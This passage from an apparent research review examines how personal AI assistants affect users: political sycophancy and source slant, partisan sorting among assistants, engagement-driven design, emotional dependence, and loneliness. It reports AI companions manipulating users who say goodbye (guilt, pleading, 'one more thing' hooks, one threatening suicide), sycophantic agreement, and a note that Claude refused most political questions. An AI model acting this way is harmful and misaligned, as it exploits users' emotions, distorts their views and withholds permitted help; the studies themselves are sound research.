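An assistant's memory could weaken this pull. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an audit of six models in which a stored note that the user was a Republican shifted the first three cited sources to the right, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. A note that the user was a Democrat shifted them left by a smaller amount, and the result was not clearly different from having no note. In another audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, and the answers depended on it. Knowing the user's politics did not always produce agreement. Claude refused to answer most users but engaged more with conservatives,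 without adopting their views.

So far the differences in sources are small, and most of what a Democrat and a Republican hear from the same assistant probably overlaps. But a personal AI learns its user's politics even if nobody writes them down for it, and the overlap could shrink as it remembers more about the user.

### Chatbots designed to reduce hostility

Researchers have also built chatbots to make partisans dislike each other less. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 3,960 American partisans to test conversations with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. Participants were less averse to talking with the chatbot than with a real opponent. They would accept almost ten minutes of contemplating their own death to avoid three minutes of talk about immigration with a real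 opponent, but only about five minutes to avoid the same talk with a chatbot.

After discussing environmental policy with the chatbot for ten minutes, 500 Democrats and Republicans felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. This is probably because they had misjudged the other party. Democrats thought Republicans cared far less about buying green products than they really do. The chatbot playing a Republican also understated this, but by less than half as much, so talking to it brought Democrats closer to the truth.

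The conversations also affected behaviour a little. After talking about immigration with a chatbot from the other party, 67% of participants chose talking with a real opponent over contemplating death, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. But in the last experiment, the increase in warmth fell from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05 within a week, and the remaining effect could be due to chance.

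*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested what kind of conversation reduces polarisation most. Each of the 1,983 participants chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot that claimed to belong to either their own party or the other one, and that either shared or opposed their position. The researchers measured affective polarisation as participants' warmth towards their own party minus their warmth towards the other. The table compares each other version of the chatbot with the one that claimed to belong to the participant's party and agreed with them.

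| Chatbot | Affective polarisation (−100 to 100) | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 |

An opponent who agrees and an ally who disagrees are both surprising, because people expect opinions to follow party. Kim and colleagues believe that this surprise caused the effect. The opponent who disagreed also had an effect, which seems to contradict them, but it disappeared when they looked only at people who had correctly recognised the chatbot's position. Participants' own opinions on the issue did not change in any version.

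An opponent who agreed with people made them warmer towards the other party, while an ally who disagreed mainly made them cooler towards their own. Both count as less polarisation, though a society is not obviously friendlier if people only like their own side less. Almost all the effects had gone a month later.

Arguing with an AI does not reliably help either. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans either debate an AI or write an essay. People who defended their own view against the AI became less hostile to the other side, and their hostility fell somewhat more than that of people who defended their view in an essay. Arguing the opposing view against the AI was no better than writing an essay for it. Overall, the AI conversations had no clear advantage over essays, but only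 58 people wrote essays, too few to detect a modest one.

All of these chatbots followed instructions that ordinary assistants don't have. The results show that a conversation with an AI can reduce hostility for a while, but not that everyday use does.

### Why it matters what users prefer

Researchers decide which chatbot a person gets in an experiment, but outside experiments people can stop using a chatbot. Kim's participants were most satisfied with the ally who agreed with them and most willing to have more such conversations. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over ones that challenged them. They also saw the agreeable ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so they would have no reason to correct for a slant in the chatbots they preferred.

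A company that made its assistant challenge users' politics could therefore lose the people it hoped to influence. Even if nobody left, post-training on people's ratings could make the assistant challenge users less often.

People seem to want only so much agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less inclined to use it again. The researchers also sent the participants' opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. These results are compatible with people preferring agreement to contradiction, because current assistants may already agree with them about as much as they like. If so, competition would keep sycophancy near its present level, and at that level the measured gaps narrowed.

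Few people choose an assistant for its politics, since politics is a small part of what they discuss with it. Kim's results also suggest that reducing political hostility need not be very unpleasant for users. The opponent who agreed with the participant reduced hostility most and lowered satisfaction least, so an assistant could mention people in the other party who share its user's view, without contradicting the user.

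### Whether partisans choose different assistants

If Democrats and Republicans used different assistants, they would have fewer common sources to hold them together. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems and then picked one to help them answer questions for money. Republicans were more likely to pick Grok, and Democrats to pick Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in the later, paid one. 71% of people went back to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

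Sorting could also reinforce itself if each company trained its model on its own users' ratings. A small difference between audiences would lead the models to answer differently, which would attract still more partisan audiences. Törnberg and colleagues tested the training step by training two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from 90% Republicans. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Some of that is random variation in training, but in all 15 runs the differences leaned the same way as the feedback. With gentler training, which was tested on two models, the copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

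The researchers then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models. After each round, a model's political position z changes according to

new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

where 0 is neutral, f is the average position in its users' feedback, η is how strongly the model responds to that feedback, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back to neutral. With the main values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, a model whose users stayed the same would settle at 0.05/0.06, or 83%, of their average position. Raising λ to 0.05 would reduce that to 50%. Whether the spiral starts at all depends on how much users care about a model's politics, and plausible values from the experiment fall on both sides of the threshold.

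Developers can stop the spiral by pooling feedback. In a test with a smaller model, the two copies differed on 32% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 4% when both learned from the whole population. A single company can pool feedback from its own users, but rivals with different audiences would have to cooperate.

In the real market, few Americans can have sorted themselves into partisan assistants so far. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 44% of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. Even if every Grok user were a Republican and every Claude user a Democrat, at most one adult in seven would be using a partisan assistant, and some of them would also be using ChatGPT.

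Pew's figures are not split by party. A market research survey, EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the ranking of assistants was much the same whatever people's politics. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, but these figures don't show which assistants they used.

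Sorting might also harm agreement on facts less than agreement on opinions. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked news headlines with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. The left-leaning chatbot drew on outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both reduced trust in false headlines, even among people on the opposite side. But people also believed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong, so partisan assistants would keep their users agreeing on facts only while the assistants on both sides were accurate.

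The same assistant may give different answers to supporters of different parties. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback labelled with each user's party, Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions, while Qwen hardly did so. A personal AI that remembers its user's politics could push apart people who use the same app, and surveys of which assistant people use would not detect this.

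### What would decide between sycophancy and common sources

The missing evidence could come from an experiment that randomly assigned thousands of Democrats and Republicans to an ordinary assistant with memory, the same assistant without memory, or no assistant, and measured their opinions over several months. If sycophancy has the larger effect, Democrats and Republicans with an assistant should end up further apart than those without one, especially if the assistant has memory. If common sources have the larger effect, the two parties should move closer together, and memory should make little difference. The platform that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built for their eight-week study of stealth persuasion shows that such an experiment is feasible, though their study had no group without an assistant.

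The researchers would need to measure positions and hostility as well as certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident in their decisions even as the gap between them narrowed, so greater confidence alone would not show that groups were moving apart. The sample would also have to be large, because chatbots told to agree made opinions less than three points more extreme, and an ordinary assistant's effect in either direction may well be smaller.

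Testing whether people sort themselves among assistants by politics would require a panel survey that records each person's party and main assistant, and tracks when they switch. The survey would be most informative just after a company visibly changed its model's politics. If partisans then moved towards the assistant that suited them, this would show that the last untested step in the spiral happens. If they stayed because of price, habit or quality, differences between audiences would be much less likely to make the models diverge politically.

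## Distraction and emotional attachment

A personal AI can also affect people by taking up their time or becoming important to them, whatever it tells them about politics or products. Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when users keep coming back. The incentive to keep users chatting is weaker for some assistants, because every reply costs money to compute. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and chats all night may lose the company money, but on a plan with ads, a longer chat gives the company more places to show ads.

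### How a product holds attention

The simplest way for a chatbot to prolong a conversation is to end each answer with a question or an offer. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, calls wordy replies and surplus follow-up questions "interaction padding". A chatbot might follow a recipe with an offer to turn it into a shopping list, and saying yes takes less effort than deciding to stop. Many of these offers are useful, so padding is hard to distinguish from good service.

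Companions tend to ask about the user. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), simulated users chatted with Replika. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of its replies and caring in 20.7%, while anger and annoyance each appeared in fewer than 1%. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with companions, and most of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and baited them into arguments. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their experiences online, so the findings can't be used to estimate how often companions behave this way.

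An assistant that can message its user first can prompt them to open the app instead of waiting for them to do so. Chen and Hiniker point to a precedent in dating apps, where Match Group drew people back with notifications that someone liked them, until the FTC obtained an order restricting its deceptive advertising. A regulator can check whether an admirer exists, but would struggle to disprove an AI companion's claim that it misses its user.

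Feeds of generated video can use endless scrolling, which *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) lists among the features that make people lose track of time. A generator can also keep making clips that suit a viewer's taste when an ordinary feed might run short of them.

An assistant's memory of its user makes it harder to switch to another, but giving the new assistant a summary of that memory reduces the difficulty. The test platform of Velez and colleagues allowed this. A familiar way of talking is harder to transfer, and people attached to a companion may care more about that than about its memory.

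*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes warmth and human-like cues as deliberate design, but allows that sycophancy may emerge from training without companies planning it. It also observes that conversations between people have natural stopping points. Unlike a friend, a chatbot never gets tired or has to leave.

### Telling distraction from time well used

Time spent with an assistant is distraction if the person, on reflection, would rather have stopped. Session length is not enough to identify distraction, because someone may spend the same hour learning to repair a boiler or putting off going to bed.

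A company could ask people what they came to do, then compare the time they planned to spend with the time they spent. It could also switch off follow-up offers for a random half of its users. If those users spent less time and were just as satisfied the next day, the offers had mostly been producing distraction. To find out what the time displaces, the company would need users to keep diaries covering the whole day, because an extra half-hour of chat could replace television, work, sleep or dinner with friends.

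The published figures fall well short of this. OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly users does not measure how much time they spend. Recent American surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about 4% of adults turn to chatbots for company and 10% for comfort or personal advice. Among teenagers, 16% use them for casual conversation. None of these figures shows what people would have done instead.

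Use is also uneven. Nguyen and colleagues obtained the chat histories of 130 Character.AI and Replika users, who had an average of 439 turns each, though half had 47 or fewer. Average minutes per user would therefore be a poor guide to typical use. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that, in research OpenAI carried out with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already struggling may use it more.

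Most people who try a companion do not seem to find it hard to stop using it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to a daily chat with a companion or to daily word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group who answered the follow-up said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. These participants had not sought out a companion, so the result is weak evidence about people who have, but it suggests that ordinary exposure seldom creates a habit.

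### What companions do when the user says goodbye

Saying goodbye signals that a person wants to stop, so anything that keeps them talking afterwards is close to a directly observable case of distraction. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

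They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

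| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave. The paper's summary calls the goodbyes "real farewells", but no real users wrote them. The audit also cannot establish intent. Character.ai, for instance, offers millions of characters written by its users, some of whom may have wanted a clingy one.

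To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six randomly chosen replies and could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
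|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

The researchers' headline figure, a rise of up to 14 times, evidently refers to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, or by 82 seconds. People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued, the person said again that they were leaving. Many people stayed polite while the program pressured them.

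De Freitas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the "one more thing" reply on a nationally representative sample of 1,160 adults. The reply worked again, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. This strengthens the laboratory result, though the same team ran both experiments with much the same set-up, and it does not show what happens in a real app after a year of daily use.

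On average, manipulative replies to goodbyes add only one to seven seconds per conversation, assuming that 11.5–23.2% of conversations include a goodbye, 37.4% of goodbyes get such a reply, and each reply adds 26 to 82 seconds. The tactic matters more for people who find it hard to refuse someone who claims to need them. Guilt played no part in the experiment, perhaps because participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier. But one woman in Nguyen's data told her AI companion that she felt "really guilty" about not making more time for it.

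Market pressure would remove only the crudest tactics. Companions that grabbed people or pleaded with them made people want to quit the app, but the tactic that kept people longest did not. Safety tests could cover both kinds of tactic. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of test conversations for companions, includes users who want to leave, and in one of its examples Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lets the user go without arguing.

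### How attachment forms

Attachment usually takes more than one conversation to form. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reviews interviews with Replika users and a 12-week study of 25 of them, in which relationships developed gradually and people valued feeling accepted and not judged.

People can turn to an AI companion at the moment they feel bad, because it is available at any hour and answers immediately. Its replies also give the impression that it understands. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this impression to seeing faces in clouds. Until recently only people produced fluent, fitting language, so readers sense a mind behind it, perhaps even when they know the writer is a computer. Users credited even ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, with empathy.

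The companion then asks questions that draw out personal details. The more a user discloses, the more the companion can refer back to, which makes its replies seem more understanding and encourages the user to disclose more.

The user also needs the companion to stay the same. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that a constant persona lets people predict how the companion will react, and so trust it. Earlier research found that people see changes in someone's morality or personality as more disruptive to identity than changes in their memories. If that holds for AI, changing a companion's tone could make it seem like a different companion to the user, even if the company preserved every stored fact about them.

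These bonds can become very strong. Active Replika users surveyed by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology. The closeness survey's 101 participants all came from Reddit communities about Replika, so they were presumably among its keenest users.

### How many users are emotionally dependent

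Emotional dependence means needing the assistant for comfort and being distressed when it is absent or changed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates something close to this. In a given week, about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that October, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

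To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote a guide that distinguishes healthy use from worrying signs, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It then estimated how much of ChatGPT's traffic showed such signs. The company warns that the numbers may change considerably as its methods improve, because even a good test for something rare produces many false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be mistakes. The test would also miss people who depend on ChatGPT but never say so.

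OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its standard tests for new models. On difficult test conversations, an automated grader found that 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, up from 50% for the previous version. These tests, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, grade the model's replies, so they don't show whether fewer users are becoming dependent.

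### What happened when companies changed the model

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had acted as romantic partners now answered advances with "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of a Reddit community posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the old version. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared posts from before and after the change and found more mourning and more signs of worse mental health in the later ones.

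Some users became emotionally attached to GPT-4o, although it was never sold as a companion. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Within days, protests led the company to restore it for paying customers. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026).

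Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, and 13% described relying on it for work, a practical form of dependence. Many protesters also objected to having had no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how common these feelings were among users.

The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it could switch models mid-chat when a conversation became emotional, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some users began building their own versions through OpenAI's developer interface, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

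Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low for a service with 800 million weekly users, so the number may have been several times higher. The percentage also understates demand for GPT-4o, because non-paying users counted towards the total but could not choose it.

*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) looks for the same pattern across many such events, 30 in all according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). It compares Reddit posts written after each disruption with the earlier trend. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose immediately. Most of these increases were larger when the company had removed or restricted the features people used to keep up the relationship.

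When a company withdraws an AI companion, users' distress reveals dependence that surveys miss. A survey can only ask people to predict how they would feel without their companion, and someone who has never gone a week without one may not know. Because the company chooses the date, the loss reaches users in good and bad periods alike, so a sudden rise in distress is hard to explain by unhappy people being more likely to have companions.

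Still, public posts probably exaggerate the reaction, since people who switch models without minding have little reason to write. People also grieve for good friends, so grief does not prove that the relationship was harmful.

These cases leave companies with a difficult choice, because changes meant to protect users hurt the most attached of them. OpenAI had already rolled back one GPT-4o update in April 2025 for being too flattering, and it presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Replika was responding to concern about children. Companies can at least soften the loss by giving notice, keeping the old version available alongside the new one for a while, or providing a proper ending. OpenAI gave about two weeks' warning in 2026. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) finds that no major platform has deliberately designed for endings.

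### When attachment helps

Some users say a companion has made them less lonely, improved their wellbeing or reduced their suicidal thoughts. Most of this evidence is self-reported, though experiments have also measured effects on loneliness. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thinks socially excluded or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. One woman in Nguyen's data described relief after talking through family conflicts with her companion, and another said hers had helped keep her alive.

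A companion can also encourage people to turn to others. The woman with the family conflicts was encouraged by hers to see a therapist and confide in friends. She opened up to others and felt that it had helped her grow, but she could not afford therapy, and the suggestion to seek it left her more distressed. Taking the companion away would not have given someone in her position access to a therapist.

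### Reliance, overreliance and harm

Nguyen and colleagues therefore avoid treating attachment itself as the problem. Their taxonomy separates three things:

- Emotional reliance is turning to an AI for comfort or help with one's feelings, which may be harmless or good.
- Emotional overreliance is reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy.
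- Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises from the relationship, such as distress, lost confidence or damage to a marriage.

One study divided overreliance into 14 behaviours that a reader could spot in a chat, and listed 35 kinds of harm. Annotators looked for these in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure roleplay. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations and at least one harm in 10.5% (12 conversations).

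The 63.2% is far above OpenAI's 0.15%, mainly because it includes much milder behaviours. The two most common were treating the AI as a genuine companion and sharing details of one's private life, which are what these apps are for. Claims that only the AI could meet the person's needs appeared in five conversations, as did statements that the person no longer needed to talk to others. Five of the conversations contained 61% of all messages showing any of the behaviours. Serious overreliance therefore seems to affect a small group intensely.

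The taxonomy does not fully separate behaviour from harm. It lists "emotional dependence" among its 14 behaviours and "dependency" and "attachment" among its harms, so some of the overlap that Nguyen and colleagues find between overreliance and harm follows from the definitions. Their data also cannot show whether one leads to the other. Half of the users whose histories had usable dates had histories spanning less than about two and a half hours.

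Openly available models could recognise 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well, so an app could watch for them and respond in proportion. For example, if someone kept asking the companion to judge their relationship, it could first ask what they think. But one in five test examples was positive, and most of these behaviours are much rarer in real chats, so false alarms would be more common there. The company would also have to analyse its users' most intimate conversations.

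The annotators found compulsive returning only once, and the models never detected it. Transcripts are a poor way to detect it, because someone who opens the app forty times a day may never mention it. The company's usage logs would show it without anyone reading the conversations.

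## Withdrawal from other people and outside views

Someone who relies on an assistant may see less of other people, or hear fewer views from outside their own circle. The first can cause the second, because friends and relatives are often the ones who tell a person they are wrong. But someone with a busy social life can also hear few outside views if everyone in their community agrees.

### Why heavy users might be lonely

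Several studies link heavy use of AI companions with loneliness. One of three possible explanations is displacement, in which people talk to and confide in the assistant instead of other people. Someone who has already talked a worry through with ChatGPT may never mention it to their sister. Displacement can happen even when people don't use an assistant for companionship, since someone who asks it for a recipe has one less reason to ring their mother.

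Alternatively, people may seek out assistants because they are already lonely. Or assistants may relieve loneliness and let shy people practise talking, in which case heavy users would be even lonelier without them.

Taking the assistant away should help distinguish these explanations. If it was replacing time with other people, its users should start to see others more. If lonely people are just more likely to use an assistant, little should change. If it was relieving their loneliness, they should feel worse.

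### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial gave people a chatbot instead of taking one away. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Participants talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

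Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life (1 to 5). Over the four weeks, people became very slightly less lonely and had very slightly less contact with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

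The table shows how the conditions differed at the end, after adjusting for starting scores and for time spent with the chatbot.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Contact with people | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | no clear difference | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | +0.03 (within chance) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | no clear difference | −0.06 | −0.03 |

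These differences are tiny. Surprisingly, though, a warm human voice did not make people more dependent than text did. Fang and colleagues found that people disclosed more in text, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking aloud. But adjusting for time may understate the harm of the voice versions. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed for only 4.4, so the adjusted results leave out any harm that voice did by keeping people talking longer.

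People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and reported more problematic use and, most clearly, more dependence. Among the heaviest users, the advantages of voice disappeared.

This link with heavy use is the trial's most quoted result, but it is a correlation. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might talk to the chatbot more and become lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start cannot correct for that, because the partner left later. The trial also provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28.

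### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested displacement more directly by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned participants to stop for two weeks or, as a control, for one day. They used a browser extension to block 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

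Two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to a point where about 54% of people are lonelier. In-person contact became more frequent, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened over time. General well-being, mood and working hours did not change detectably.

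The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. This suggests that an assistant can displace contact with other people without acting as a friend. About 8% of those who gave up AI described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead of a chatbot. Another 9% credited more free time or fewer distractions from their devices. Lost time does not explain the effect well, because people who had been spending longer with AI each day gained no more from stopping, though those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did.

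The trial has several weaknesses. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of those who gave up AI, who could earn an $80 bonus. Zhao and colleagues found similar results after correcting for this, but they could only correct for differences they had measured. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. Two weeks after the trial ended, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, even though people could use AI again. Participants may have kept up their new habits, or the 442 who answered that survey may have differed from the rest.

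The evidence still favours displacement over the other two explanations for this kind of user. The effect on each person is small, but nearly everyone who uses an assistant for practical questions is exposed to it.

### Companions over a year

Users of companion apps might respond differently, because they go to the app for company. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later, and to confide in it more. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

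Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement. But they measured chatbot use, personal contact and well-being at the same time, so it could instead be that people who lose touch with friends turn to Character.AI. When the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and later use, chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample had also dropped out. The survey results fit both explanations about equally well.

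Some trials have found benefits. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students who used a companion designed for wellness reported better emotional and general well-being than students without it. In another experiment, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a companion, but the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

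People can also grow attached to an AI companion without benefiting from it. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 2,028 British adults talked with an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the month, people grew sadder at the thought of parting from the AI, especially from the relationship-seeking versions. The conversations had no detectable benefit for their mental or social health.

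AI companions may both help and harm isolated people the most. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) draws on earlier studies in which companions made isolated users feel heard, but heavy and emotionally dependent use displaced human contact, particularly among people who already had little support. An average across all users could hide both effects.

### Teenagers

About three-quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion, and more than half use one at least a few times a month, according to a 2025 survey cited by Zhang and colleagues. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support. Nearly a third of teenagers surveyed in the same period said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, which is the closest of these figures to a measure of AI replacing human contact.

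Even that figure does not show that they confided in people less overall, because some may have told the AI things they would otherwise have told nobody. The trials described above tested adults, so they do not show whether teenagers gain or lose friends by using companions. A trial like that of Zhao and colleagues, run with parents' consent and with daily records of whom the teenagers saw, would be much more informative than another survey of how many have tried the apps.

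### What flattering advice does to relationships

An assistant can make people find human company less satisfying before it leads them to spend less time with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people in four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks, each with a different version of it. One version affirmed whatever people thought, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them. The fourth group had no AI.

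People who used the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real-life social contact than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they did not spend less time with others. The sycophantic AI made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did, and this statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, a single sycophantic conversation made people expect that a friend, partner or relative would need more effort to understand them, and feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

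This could be an early stage of withdrawal, since people may eventually see less of friends they find less satisfying. Three weeks is too short to tell whether they do. The effect was no stronger among people with weak social ties, so any withdrawal would not be confined to those who are already isolated.

Quarrels can end friendships more directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

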